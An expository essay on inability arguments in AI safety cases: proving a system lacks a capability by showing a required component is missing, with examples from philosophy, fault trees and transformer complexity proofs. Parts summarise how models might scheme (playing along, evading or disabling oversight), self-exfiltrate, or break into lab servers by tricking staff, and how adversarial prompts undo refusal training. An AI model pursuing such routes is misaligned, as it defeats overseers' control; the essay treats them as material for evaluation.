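# Judging that an AI system lacks a capability by checking for the components it requires

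## The form of the argument and what it assumes

AI evaluators often have to establish what a system cannot do. Before releasing a language model (a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text a user gives it), a developer may want evidence that the model could not help someone make a pathogen or break into a power company's network. The obvious way to check is to give the system the task. Where that is impractical, an evaluator can instead identify a component that the task requires, check whether the system has it, and, if it is missing, conclude that the system cannot do the task.

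Written out, the argument takes three lines.

1. Nothing can have the capability without the component.
2. This system lacks the component.
3. So this system lacks the capability.

Line 1 is the requirement premise and line 2 is the absence premise. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of the premises. In logical notation, with C for having the capability, K for having the component and s for the system, the argument is: for all x, Cx → Kx; ¬Ks; therefore ¬Cs.

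A vehicle needs an energy source to climb a hill under its own power, so a vehicle without one cannot do it. An inspector can conclude this without starting the vehicle or knowing how engines work. The vehicle can still roll down the hill, and a truck can tow it up, but neither contradicts the conclusion, because rolling down is not climbing and a towed vehicle is not moving under its own power. Without the phrase "under its own power", the requirement premise would be false, because towing would be a counterexample.

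The argument can show that a system lacks a capability, but not that it has one. A vehicle with a full tank may still be unable to climb a hill because it has no wheels. The argument also requires the missing component to be necessary for the capability, not just sufficient. Even if a petrol engine would get a vehicle up the hill, a vehicle without one could have an electric motor that does the same.

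Philosophers of biology discussed a mistake similar to that last one decades ago. *Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) describes the problem, which Carl Hempel had already identified. Suppose a biologist wants to infer that an animal has a heart because its blood circulates. If the biologist assumes only that a heart would produce circulation, the conclusion doesn't follow, since something else might produce it. If the biologist assumes that only a heart would produce circulation, the conclusion follows, but the assumption is false because surgeons have fitted vertebrates with artificial pumps. The component argument uses the same conditional in the other direction (no heart, so no circulation) and has the same problem. To conclude that a system lacks a capability because it lacks a component, one must assume that nothing else could produce the capability, which is often false. The more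 plausible assumption, that the component would produce the capability, doesn't support the conclusion.

### What having a capability means

The argument's conclusion is a claim about what a system can do, so it needs a definition of capability. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose one that builds on older philosophical work on human abilities. Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". Their exact version replaces trying with something an evaluator can test. A model can do X if there is some set of background conditions (such as a way of prompting it and a way of sampling its output) under which, reliably across test questions, the model's output succeeds at X if aiming at X is the best explanation of that output.

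The test for aiming is to alter the question, and it applies whether or not the model has intentions. If a model answers "57" to 23 + 34 by adding, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23 and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the sign. A model instructed to output 57 for every question fails this test, so its correct answer is not evidence that it can add.

A capability, then, is what a system would reliably do under stated conditions if someone set it to the task, whether or not it has yet done so. A system's never having done something therefore doesn't show that it can't. A car that has stood in a garage since it left the factory has never climbed a hill, but that is no evidence about whether it could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on abilities compares them to dispositions such as fragility, the disposition to break when struck. A glass is fragile even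 if nobody has struck it. Harding and Sharadin make the corresponding point with the psychologists' distinction between competence and performance. Someone who can tell real Ming vases from forgeries may still get them wrong in a badly lit room.

Harding and Sharadin's most useful case for AI is refusal. Developers commonly train models on human ratings of their answers, and a model trained this way produces hate speech in far fewer settings than before. But adversarial prompts get around the training, and a little further training undoes it. Harding and Sharadin conclude that the training mostly changes how often the model tries, not what happens when it tries, so a refusal is not evidence about what the model could do. Recent guidance still conflates refusal with inability. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of an argument from limited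 capability in which a system cannot cause serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it, and pairs this claim with the observation that training enforces refusal. On the conditional account, the observation doesn't support the claim.

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge a hard case here. If refusal training worked so well that no prompt could ever produce an attempt, it would be natural to say that the model had lost the ability, even though "it would succeed if it tried" might still be true. They suggest a possible repair, which is to require that some action practically available to the model would bring about X if the model attempted it. They treat the case as hypothetical.

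The definition's treatment of reliability also affects what a component argument can establish. A program that emits words at random will occasionally emit a correct proof, but nobody would say it is able to prove things. Harding and Sharadin allow, though, that for some harmful outputs a single success may be worth worrying about, and a lucky success may not require every component that reliable success does.

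The other is the boundary of the system. They take a language model to be its parameters and architecture, and treat prompts, filters and surrounding software as conditions of the test. A model behind a perfect content filter keeps its general ability to produce the harmful text, while the combination of model and filter lacks it. Conversely, an inexperienced programmer may be able to write malware with the help of a model that could not write it alone, much as a vehicle can be moved by a tow rope. An evaluator who cares about harm in the world usually cares about such assisted cases too, so both premises have to be about the same thing: the bare model, the model with its tools, or the model together with a person.

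### Components, and why the argument can do without the mechanism

A functional component is anything that people pick out by the job it does for a capability. "Energy source" is a functional description; "forty-litre steel petrol tank" is not. The term covers things of quite different sorts:

- A resource, such as access to a second computer for a system that is to copy itself there.
- An architectural part, such as a store that keeps information between conversations, for a system that is to learn a customer's habits over a month.
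- A cognitive function, such as keeping track of what someone else believes, for a system that is to deceive that person through a long negotiation.
- A narrower skill, such as writing code that runs, for a system that is to build malware.

Each of these is only a claimed requirement. For example, a system without a memory store can still use last week's notes if a user pastes them into the conversation. A missing resource is especially weak evidence that a system will continue to lack a capability, because the system may acquire the resource later. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), which deals with AI systems that might covertly pursue their own aims, notes that a highly autonomous system could obtain missing access and tools without its developer intending it.

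The standard way to arrive at a list of such components is what Cummins calls functional analysis. To explain how something manages a complicated task, Cummins breaks the capacity down into simpler capacities that amount to the complicated one when they are exercised in an organised way. His plainest example is an assembly line, which can produce its product because each station can complete its own task and the tasks happen in the right order. The simpler capacities in this example belong to parts of the system, but they can also belong to the whole system, as when someone who knows nothing about cooking bakes a cake by following a recipe whose steps, such as stirring, take no special skill.

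The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* works through colour vision in the same way. Three kinds of cone cell in the retina respond differently to different wavelengths of light, connections within the retina combine the responses, and the resulting signal travels to the visual cortex. Each of those capacities has its own analysis, down to the chemistry of the pigments. The analysis sets out which jobs have to be done, and a separate, later stage identifies the physical structures that do them.

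The component argument needs only an analysis of which components a capability requires. It doesn't need mechanistic understanding, meaning knowledge of the internal computation by which a system produces its behaviour. An evaluator can know that a car factory must have something that fits wheels without knowing whether a person or a robot fits them, and can then check whether cars leave the line with wheels on. This is a considerable advantage when evaluating large language models, because they are so opaque.

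However, the analysis explains how a system that has the capability comes to have it, which doesn't establish that other systems need the same components. To prove that a component is necessary, someone has to show that every set of components sufficient for the capability includes it.

### One job, many mechanisms

The main reason to doubt such a demonstration is multiple realisability. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, describes this as one cognitive kind having more than one relevantly different physical basis. People have memories through the hippocampus, bees through structures called mushroom bodies, and implanted chips might one day support memory without neurons. The idea entered philosophy through Hilary Putnam's argument that mammals, reptiles and molluscs can all feel pain though their brains differ widely. It also holds for simple mechanical devices, and the Stanford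 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* mentions mousetraps and valve lifters.

The premise that a component is absent can be wrong because different things can fill the same role (multiple realisability). An inspector who finds no fuel tank and reports that the vehicle has no energy source may have missed a battery, a tank of compressed air or a wound spring. The energy may also be in the motion of the whole vehicle rather than in any one part, as when a vehicle that has just rolled down one slope coasts some way up the next.

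The requirement premise can also fail when a different design doesn't need the component's job done at all. Someone who had only ever seen manual petrol cars might list a clutch among the things a car needs to climb hills. Most electric cars have no clutch, and nothing else in them does a clutch's job, because an electric motor can start from rest while connected to the wheels. This is the more worrying failure for AI, where the list of components usually comes from studying people.

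One remedy is to describe the component more abstractly. Cummins remarks that nobody can deduce hearts from circulation and that the most anyone can deduce is "circulators". Similarly, "energy source" is a safer requirement than "petrol". But a more abstract description covers more ways of doing the job, which makes it harder to be sure that nothing in the system does it. At the extreme, the requirement premise is true only because it is empty, as in "to circulate blood, a body needs something that circulates blood". Energy makes a good example because it avoids both problems. Physics guarantees that every vehicle needs it, and an inspector can look for it without first finding out whether the vehicle climbs, but few components of thought meet both of these conditions.

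Another remedy is to narrow the claim. Cummins considers this move on behalf of Ernest Nagel, who had read statements of function as statements of necessity. Perhaps hearts are not necessary for circulation in general, but are necessary in present-day vertebrates that no surgeon has altered. Cummins rejects this as an account of what functions are, because a person's left kidney has the function of removing waste from the blood but isn't necessary while the right one works. I think an evaluator can legitimately narrow the claim, provided they narrow the verdict to match, but the kidney example still raises a problem. A system may have two ways of doing the same job, so the absence of one is weak evidence that it can't do the job.

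Philosophers still disagree about how common multiple realisation is. Polger reports that critics have re-examined the famous cases and found them weaker than they looked. In one, experimenters redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the auditory cortex. The animals could apparently still see, but much worse than normal ferrets, and their auditory cortex had developed some of the anatomy of visual cortex. Perhaps, then, there are fewer ways of doing a hard job than philosophers assumed. This is limited comfort to someone assessing a dangerous system, because a system without the usual component may still have the capability in a weaker form, as the ferrets apparently did.

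The argument can still have value when proof is unavailable. Cummins accepts the inference from photosynthesis to chlorophyll as an inference to the best explanation, because the only good account of photosynthesis in a plant involves chlorophyll. An evaluator can likewise argue that a capability requires a component because every known account of the capability involves it. That conclusion is only as strong as the search for other accounts.

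### When evaluators need it

Sometimes it isn't feasible to test a capability directly. Harding and Sharadin list capabilities that may never have a standard test, among them synthesising novel pathogens and convincing people with depression to harm themselves. Testing whether a system can rob a real bank would be a crime. Testing whether it can run a company for five years would take five years, and other tests are too expensive for anyone to fund.

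Direct tests are also better at showing that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. Reliable success under one set of conditions is enough to show that the model has it. On the conditional account, the model lacks the capability only if no such set exists, and evaluators can try only some of the prompts, tools and retries that might improve its performance. If the requirement premise is sound, the absence of a required component would rule out reliable success under the untried conditions too.

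This makes the argument attractive for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one based on inability, which argues that the system poses no unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. In *Safety Cases* (2024), evaluators choose proxy tasks that a system must be able to do to carry out the harmful plan. The claim that the plan requires these narrower skills is a requirement premise.

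The remaining alternative is to examine the system's internals. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* says that an inability argument could in theory rest on an understanding of the system, but relies on capability tests instead. However, Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, revives Ned Block's example of an enormous table that pairs every possible input with a suitable output. The table's answers could match those of a system that reasons, so no test of outputs would reveal that reasoning was absent. The table is also a counterexample to any premise that producing those outputs requires reasoning.

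## Listing what a capability requires

Ned Block's table is a counterexample because it produces the same outputs in a second way. A route to a capability is a set of components that together are enough for it. A required component must appear in every route, so an evaluator can work out what to look for in three steps.

1. State the capability, including the setting, the resources the system may use and how often it has to succeed.
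2. List every route to it.
3. Keep only the components that appear in all the routes.

Suppose an accounting firm wants to know whether an AI system can add up a folder of 300 photographed receipts, correct to the penny, at least 19 times out of 20. The system has to read the figures off the photographs (A). It could then do the long addition itself, in writing (B), or write a short program (D) and run it on a computer (E). The two routes, {A, B} and {A, D, E}, share only A. A system that can't read the photographs will therefore fail, but one that is bad at long addition may still succeed by using a program.

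What a task requires depends heavily on how the task is specified. Suppose a firm wants an AI system to total 300 photographed receipts. If the firm forbids running code, the system has to do the long addition itself. If someone has already typed out the figures, it doesn't have to read photographs. If a rough total will do, it can add up a sample of the receipts and multiply, so it doesn't have to add 300 figures reliably.

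For dangerous capabilities, *Safety cases for frontier AI* sketches what such a statement might include. In its hypothetical example, anyone with a free account can use the model, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff. The verdict allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and in scaffolds (software that gives a model tools, memory or repeated attempts), and for further training with over 10% of the computing power of the original training. Once improvements exceed these allowances, the developer has to make a new case. The sketch defines unacceptable risk as a chance of at least one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. An evaluator would still have to translate that threshold into the success rate the system would need on a particular task.

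The procedure usually goes wrong at the second step. Suppose the folder also contains a typed card statement showing the month's total. The system can copy the total without reading any photographs, so the task doesn't require A. Finding another route can remove components from the list but never add one. An incomplete search can therefore only err by making the capability look more demanding than it is, which leads evaluators to declare systems incapable when they aren't. A mathematical proof can rule out further routes only occasionally.

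### Cut sets and a shortcut

Reliability engineers use the same structure in fault-tree analysis, which traces the failure of a whole system, such as a reactor losing its cooling, back to combinations of failed parts. A minimal path set is a set of parts that keeps the system running, with no part to spare. A minimal cut set is a set of parts whose joint failure stops the system, again with no part to spare. Routes correspond to path sets. Writing C for the capability, the receipts example becomes:

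C ↔ (A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ D ∧ E) ↔ A ∧ (B ∨ D) ∧ (B ∨ E)

The middle expression lists the routes, and the one on the right lists the cut sets, which are {A}, {B, D} and {B, E}. A required component is the only member of a cut set. Engineers call such a component a single point of failure.

Larger cut sets are also useful to an evaluator when a capability has no single required component that anyone could test for. A system can add up the receipts by long addition or by programming, so neither is required on its own, but a system that lacks both can't do it. The requirement premise is then that anything with the capability must have B or D, and the absence premise has to be that the system lacks both.

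Listing every route quickly becomes impractical. A plan with ten steps and two ways of doing each step has 1,024 routes. An evaluator can instead check one component at a time by imagining a system that has everything except that component and any means of acquiring it. If that system could still do the task, the task doesn't require the component. The ten-step plan takes 20 of these checks. Someone still has to think of the workarounds, but experts are well placed to do that. A security specialist asked how to break into a company without finding any flaw in its software will probably suggest tricking an employee into revealing a password.

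### Capability graphs

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities rarely write out routes. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* describes a four-step procedure that they follow, often implicitly. The first step is threat modelling, which means working out how a system could come to cause a particular harm. This produces a graph with no loops, in which the nodes are capabilities and the arrows are "dependencies or influences" between them. Evaluators then design tasks that measure the capabilities, run the tasks to estimate how likely the model is to manage each one, and combine the estimates into a probability that it has the capability of concern.

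An inability argument has to distinguish the components a capability depends on from those that only influence it. Good spelling influences a system's ability to defraud people, because it makes fraudulent emails more convincing, but a system that spells badly may still be able to do it. If a component is missing, an evaluator can infer that the system lacks the capability only when the capability depends on that component.

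The graph also needs to show which components are alternatives. In the same work's account, a system can scheme, or covertly pursue unintended aims, only if it can realise that someone with opposing goals has influence over whether it achieves its own. It must also be able to think of and carry out at least one of three responses: playing along for now, evading or disabling the oversight, or changing the other party's goals. Scheming always requires the realisation but doesn't require any particular response, so evidence that a model can't evade oversight is no evidence that it can't play along.

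A model that can't scheme could still cause the same harms if a malicious person fine-tuned it (trained it further on chosen examples) to carry out a plan it couldn't have devised. So even if a model acting alone would need the ability to scheme, one fine-tuned by an attacker may not.

### The objection from joint emergence

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, objects that ordinary capability graphs can't express conjunction, where a capability needs two others together, or joint emergence, where two capabilities produce a third that neither produces alone. This is true of graphs as Spera defines them, in which an arrow from one capability to another means that the first is enough for the second, so several arrows into the same node are alternatives. But if an arrow marks a dependency, as it can in the scheming work, two arrows into a node mean that the capability needs both.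 Such a graph can express conjunction, but alternatives are hard to express in it. The receipts example involves both, so neither sort of graph is enough for it.

Spera's remedy is a hypergraph, in which one arrow can start from several nodes at once. The receipts example needs two such arrows, {A, B} → C and {A, D, E} → C. We can find what a system can do by starting with the components it has, adding everything they jointly enable, and repeating until nothing new appears. The result is called the closure of the starting set.

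Spera then proves that combining two safe systems can produce an unsafe one. Suppose capabilities u₁ and u₂ together enable a forbidden capability f, and there are no other arrows. A system with only u₁ can't reach f, nor can one with only u₂, but the two systems together can. Similarly, if a model can read receipts and write code but can't add reliably, neither it nor a computer can total the receipts alone, but the two together can.

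This doesn't undermine an argument that a single system with fixed tools lacks a capability. If every route to f contains some component K, no combination of other components, however surprising, can reach f. An evaluator may have overlooked a combination that reaches f without K, but any incomplete search carries that risk.

Joint emergence does affect the absence premise, because a system that starts without K may still be able to get it from what it has. For example, a system with money but no computer can rent one. The evaluator therefore has to show that K is missing from the closure of the system's components, which includes whatever the system can get by using them, and not just from the components it starts with. Joint emergence also means that verdicts about individual systems may not hold for those systems combined. Two systems that each lack a different required component may both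 be unable to do something alone but able to do it together.

Another of Spera's theorems supports inability claims. In the hypergraph model, every subset of a safe set of capabilities is safe. So if an AI system can't do a task with a browser and a code interpreter, it can't do it without them either. But the theorem assumes that adding a component never prevents a system from doing a task, and extra tools can distract a real system. An evaluator who relies on this inference should also test the system with fewer tools.

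The proof about combination is elementary, as Spera acknowledges. The rest of the work, a company preprint whose method has a provisional patent, warrants more caution. Spera examined 900 records of multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks and reports that 42.6% contain a conjunctive dependency. An automatic rule identified many of these dependencies, and Spera had not yet completed the planned replication on two further datasets. The preprint's three-capability example also contradicts its theorem that adding capabilities brings diminishing returns. In that example, adding u₂ to an empty set yields one capability, but adding it when u₁ is already present yields two.

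### Proxy tasks

Someone has to think of the routes, whichever notation an evaluator uses. *Safety Cases* sets out a proxy-task argument with six premises, in which a red team, a group that plays the role of the attacker, does this.

1. The red team has identified strategies that users or the AI system could use to cause an unacceptable outcome if nothing restricted the system.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a system that can't do them can't carry out those strategies.
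3. The system can't do the proxy tasks, even after developers fine-tune it on them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has at the proxy tasks.
5. The system will remain unable to do them throughout the deployment, even as it learns or people modify it.
6. The red team is "sufficiently competitive" with users and the AI system at finding strategies.

The third and fourth premises establish that the system lacks the component now, and the fifth extends this to the whole deployment. The fourth premise can also fail if there is a route that developers haven't listed. In an example from *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, a model can solve physics problems either by deriving an exact answer or by programming a simulation. If the model is better at simulation but developers fine-tune it only on exact derivations, it will look less capable than it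 is.

The second premise is a requirement premise, but it covers only the strategies on the red team's list. The sixth premise turns it into a requirement for the harm itself. If a user finds a strategy that the red team missed, the system can be dangerous even though the first five premises are all true.

*Safety Cases* accepts that red teams will miss some strategies, so it asks for a competitive red team rather than a complete list of them. For human attackers, developers would have to identify who the attackers might be, what resources they have and how motivated they are. For strategies that the AI system might devise, developers could test how well it plans. Using this test is also a component argument, since it assumes that a system needs to be good at planning to find a harmful strategy that nobody anticipated.

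The original requirement premise was that the capability cannot be achieved without the component. With the weaker version, the verdict rests on a forecast that nobody will find a way to do so during the deployment. New scaffolds and ways of prompting make that hard to forecast. For example, chain of thought, in which a model writes out its working before answering, greatly improved the performance of language models. *Safety Cases* therefore recommends a margin of safety, which developers can demonstrate by showing that the system fails even at much easier versions of the dangerous task.

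A good proxy is hard to design, even for a strategy that the red team has listed. The first two columns below give the illustrative examples from *Safety Cases*, and the third adds a way a system might fail the proxy and still carry out the strategy.

| Strategy | Proxy task | Possible workaround |
|---|---|---|
| A terrorist asks a chatbot for detailed instructions for making a bioweapon | Score above 50% on questions about bioweapon development | The chatbot knows one procedure well and little else |
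| An AI system survives and copies itself on the internet, making money as it goes | Set up an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs, using a browser | The system earns money elsewhere, or pays someone to open the account |
| An AI system breaks into a lab's servers through the network to steal another model | Identify weaknesses in login systems, given a list of relevant information | The system tricks an employee into revealing a password |

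In the third proxy, the evaluator supplies the relevant information, so the test is easier than a real attack, in which the system would have to find that information itself. Failing the test is therefore stronger evidence of inability, provided that the attack has to involve finding such a weakness.

### Checklists drawn from human cognition

A red team considers one harm at a time. Some researchers start instead from a theory of human cognition and derive a single list for intelligence in general. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, count an AI system as an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. They list ten abilities, each worth 10% of a total score:

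- general knowledge
- mathematics
- reading and writing
- reasoning about unfamiliar problems
- working memory
- long-term memory storage
- long-term memory retrieval
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Hendrycks and colleagues scored OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) at 27% and GPT-5 (2025) at 57%, with both at zero for long-term memory storage. They list no scores for other models on their definition's website.

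The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of how human mental abilities are organised. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues started with a version of the theory that has 16 broad abilities, dropped six physical or sensory ones, and built the ten items on their list from the rest.

Psychologists arrived at the theory mainly through factor analysis, a statistical method that groups together tests on which the same people tend to do well. Factor analysis shows how people differ, not what a task requires. An ability that everyone had to the same degree would cause no differences in scores, so it wouldn't appear as a factor even if every task required it. People who do a task well may also typically have an ability the task doesn't require. Most programmers can hear, but deaf people write software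 too, so programming doesn't require auditory processing even in humans.

The ten abilities are requirements for AGI because the definition stipulates them. A system with no long-term memory storage is not an AGI in this sense, whatever else it can do, but we can't infer from this whether it can do a particular task. Hendrycks and colleagues say that some strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before AGI, such as AI that can create a pandemic pathogen or run sophisticated cyber campaigns against critical infrastructure. A low AGI score is therefore little reassurance about either danger.

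Hendrycks and colleagues also try to discount alternative routes, which they call compensatory strategies, such as relying on a very long context window (the text a model can take in at once) to make up for missing long-term storage. They object that this is inefficient and expensive, and that it fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They may be right, but whether it fails has to be checked for each long task. A system that keeps notes in files and rereads the relevant ones each morning may manage a month-long project without either a huge context window or any lasting change to the model. *A Definition of AGI* also leaves some conditions open. For example, it doesn't state whether prompted performance is enough, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, points out.

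The total score doesn't treat the ten abilities as requirements either. If a task requires a component, strength elsewhere can't make up for its absence, whereas an average lets one ability compensate for another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the score on these grounds. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) gives the example of a system that scores 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage, but still earns nine points for speed. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total can mislead and recommend reporting all ten scores.

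*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), also lists ten abilities, but not the same ten. It includes attention, social cognition and metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking), which Hendrycks and colleagues do not list separately. It leaves out speed because speed depends partly on hardware and networks. Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its built-in tools, so a built-in search tool would count towards its abilities, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues regard reliance on search as a way of masking a weak memory.

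Burnell and colleagues think some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to artificial systems. They predict only that a system with a significant weakness in one of their ten faculties will probably be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. This is a weaker claim than that a particular task requires a particular faculty. Because the prediction doesn't identify the tasks, it can't support a conclusion about whether a system can do any particular one.

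An evaluator can still take candidates from either list and ask, for each one, whether a system could do the stated task without it. The receipts task clearly doesn't require auditory processing. It doesn't require visual processing either, because the system could use the card statement instead, but an evaluator might miss that.

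## Requirements that can be proved

A mathematical proof that a capability requires a component rules out every route to the capability without that component, including routes that experts may overlook. Only a few requirement premises have been proved. The strongest proofs concern information and apply to any system. Others apply only to a particular design, such as a single artificial neuron or a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models.

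### Information

Suppose a computer picks a 20-bit number at random from the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possibilities. If nothing that reaches an AI system depends on the number, the system has about a one in a million chance of guessing it in one try.

The proof takes one line. Call the secret S and the guess G. Since nothing the system receives depends on S, the guess is statistically independent of the secret, so

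P(G = S) = Σ P(G = g) × P(S = g) = 2⁻²⁰ × Σ P(G = g) = 2⁻²⁰

where the sums run over all the possible guesses g. The system's internals don't appear anywhere in this. Even Block's table, which has an entry for every possible input, would do no better, because the input is the same whatever the secret is. The required component is a channel, meaning anything that makes what the system receives depend on the secret.

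A similar limit applies when a system can see only part of what it needs. *LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026), a preprint by a master's student, proves that if two equally likely situations look identical to a system but call for opposite answers, its average accuracy on them can't exceed 1/2. In Liu's example, a computer picks two random bits and the system has to work out whether they differ. If it sees only one of the bits, it will be right half the time. More reasoning helps a system use the information it has, but only a new observation or data source can reveal the other bit. Conversely, if a system that supposedly sees only one bit is right far more than half the time, an evaluator can conclude that it almost certainly has some way to get information about the other.

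These results depend on the exact conditions. If the system gets 1,000 guesses at the 20-bit number and is told whether each is right, its chance of success rises to about one in a thousand. If the program that checks the guesses runs slightly longer when more of the leading bits are correct, the system can use the timing to correct one bit after another, and needs at most 21 guesses. If a person chose the number, it may be easier to guess because it could be something like a birthday.

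### Exclusive-or and the perceptron

In Liu's example, a system that sees both bits has all the information it needs, but it may still fail because of its design. A threshold unit, the simplest artificial neuron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. No single threshold unit can compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1.

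To prove this, call the bits x₁ and x₂, the weights w₁ and w₂, and the threshold t. The unit outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t. Each of the four possible inputs puts a condition on the weights.

| x₁ | x₂ | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ t |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > t |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > t |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ t |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is at least 0, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights and threshold works.

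Three units can compute exclusive-or. One outputs 1 if at least one bit is 1 (x₁ + x₂ > 0.5), another outputs 1 if both are (x₁ + x₂ > 1.5), and the third subtracts the second output from the first and outputs 1 if the result is above 0.5. A single unit can also do it if it receives the product x₁x₂ as an extra input, since x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. So exclusive-or requires something that combines the two bits before the final sum, but not necessarily a second layer.

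Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved more general results in *Perceptrons* (1969). Their perceptron is a threshold unit whose inputs are the results of smaller tests, each covering a limited number of dots in a picture. They proved that a perceptron can determine whether the number of black dots is odd only if at least one of its tests covers every dot. Exclusive-or is the case with two dots. They also proved that determining whether a figure is in one piece requires tests that cover more dots as the picture gets larger.

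To prove the result about odd numbers, suppose that there are n dots and no test looks at more than k of them. Averaging the perceptron's total minus its threshold over every rearrangement of the dots gives a polynomial in the number of black dots, with degree at most k. For the perceptron to be right, this polynomial has to change sign each time the number of black dots goes up by one, from 0 to n. A polynomial that changes sign n times has degree at least n, so k must be n.

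Minsky and Papert had no such theorem about networks with several layers. They reported an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and called for research to confirm or reject it. Many readers nevertheless took the book to show that neural networks in general were a dead end. Popular histories blame it for the field's decline in the 1970s, though historians disagree about how much it mattered. Researchers already knew that a network with more layers could compute exclusive-or, but they lacked a good way to train one. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams trained multilayer networks on exclusive-or and other problems using backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error. The theorems about perceptrons remain true, but they do not apply to those networks.

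### One pass through a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer passes these tokens through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, every position gathers information from the positions before it, and all positions do this at the same time. One run through the layers, called a single pass, produces one new token. A longer input adds computation within each layer but doesn't add layers, so a model with 80 layers performs 80 rounds of computation in sequence whether the input has ten tokens or 100,000.

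Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, turned this observation into a theorem about logical circuits. A circuit consists of gates that each take in bits and output a bit. A threshold gate, for example, outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input and the depth (the longest chain of gates from input to output) stays fixed. They proved that a single pass of a log-precision transformer can't solve any problem outside TC⁰. "Log-precision" means that the numbers inside the model have a length in bits proportional to the logarithm of the number of tokens, which is enough to identify any position in the text (about 20 bits for a million tokens).

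Threshold gates can count, so the bound doesn't rule out telling whether the number of dots is odd. It does rule out solving some other problems, but for most of them the proof also needs an unproved assumption.

| Problem | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|
| Follow any given finite-state machine (a device with a fixed number of settings) through a long series of inputs | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| Tell whether one place is reachable from another along one-way streets | TC⁰ ≠ NL |
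| Tell whether a set of simple if-then rules is consistent | TC⁰ ≠ P |
| Tell whether a given grammar can produce a given sentence | TC⁰ ≠ P |
| Tell whether any assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true | TC⁰ ≠ NP |
| Compute the permanent of a matrix (like the determinant, but with no minus signs) | None |

P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. NC¹ and NL are smaller classes inside P. NC¹ allows a circuit's depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length, and NL restricts a computer to a very small memory but lets it guess. Nearly all complexity theorists expect TC⁰ to be smaller than each of these classes, but nobody has proved that it is smaller than even NP.

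Two results together show, without any unproved assumption, that log-precision transformers cannot compute the permanent. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a 1999 proof by Eric Allender that the permanent lies outside a slightly stricter version of TC⁰, and *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) shows that these transformers fall within that version. Other candidates for problems outside TC⁰ remain unsettled. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) considers how mastery spreads through a deep tree of prerequisites, and leaves open whether the general problem lies outside TC⁰.

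The bound also depends on how one idealises a transformer. Earlier proofs showed that transformers could carry out any computation if their numbers were infinitely precise. Other proofs showed that transformers couldn't even tell whether most bits in a string are 1 if attention (the mechanism by which a position gathers information from others) was restricted to a few chosen positions. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) lists several more bounds for different precisions and kinds of attention. But *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, finds that essentially all known results place transformers inside TC⁰ when they answer immediately.

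### Letting the model write first

Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their theorem doesn't cover a model that reads its own output, as chatbots do. After writing a token, the model adds it to the input and runs the input through all its layers again. The number of sequential steps therefore grows with the length of the text, and a model that writes out intermediate results can use each one to compute the next.

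Suppose there are five cups in a row and a long list of instructions for rearranging them. To give the final order immediately, a model must combine all the instructions within its fixed number of layers. If it instead writes down the order after each instruction, it only has to apply one instruction at a time to the order it just wrote.

How much this helps depends on how much the model writes. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out what transformers can compute with chains of different lengths, measured relative to the input length n.

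| Tokens in the chain | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| Proportional to log n | Little or nothing more; following one-way streets is still out of reach if NL is larger than L, the class of problems solvable in logarithmic memory |
| Proportional to n | Follow any finite-state machine |
| Polynomial in n | Solve exactly the problems in P |

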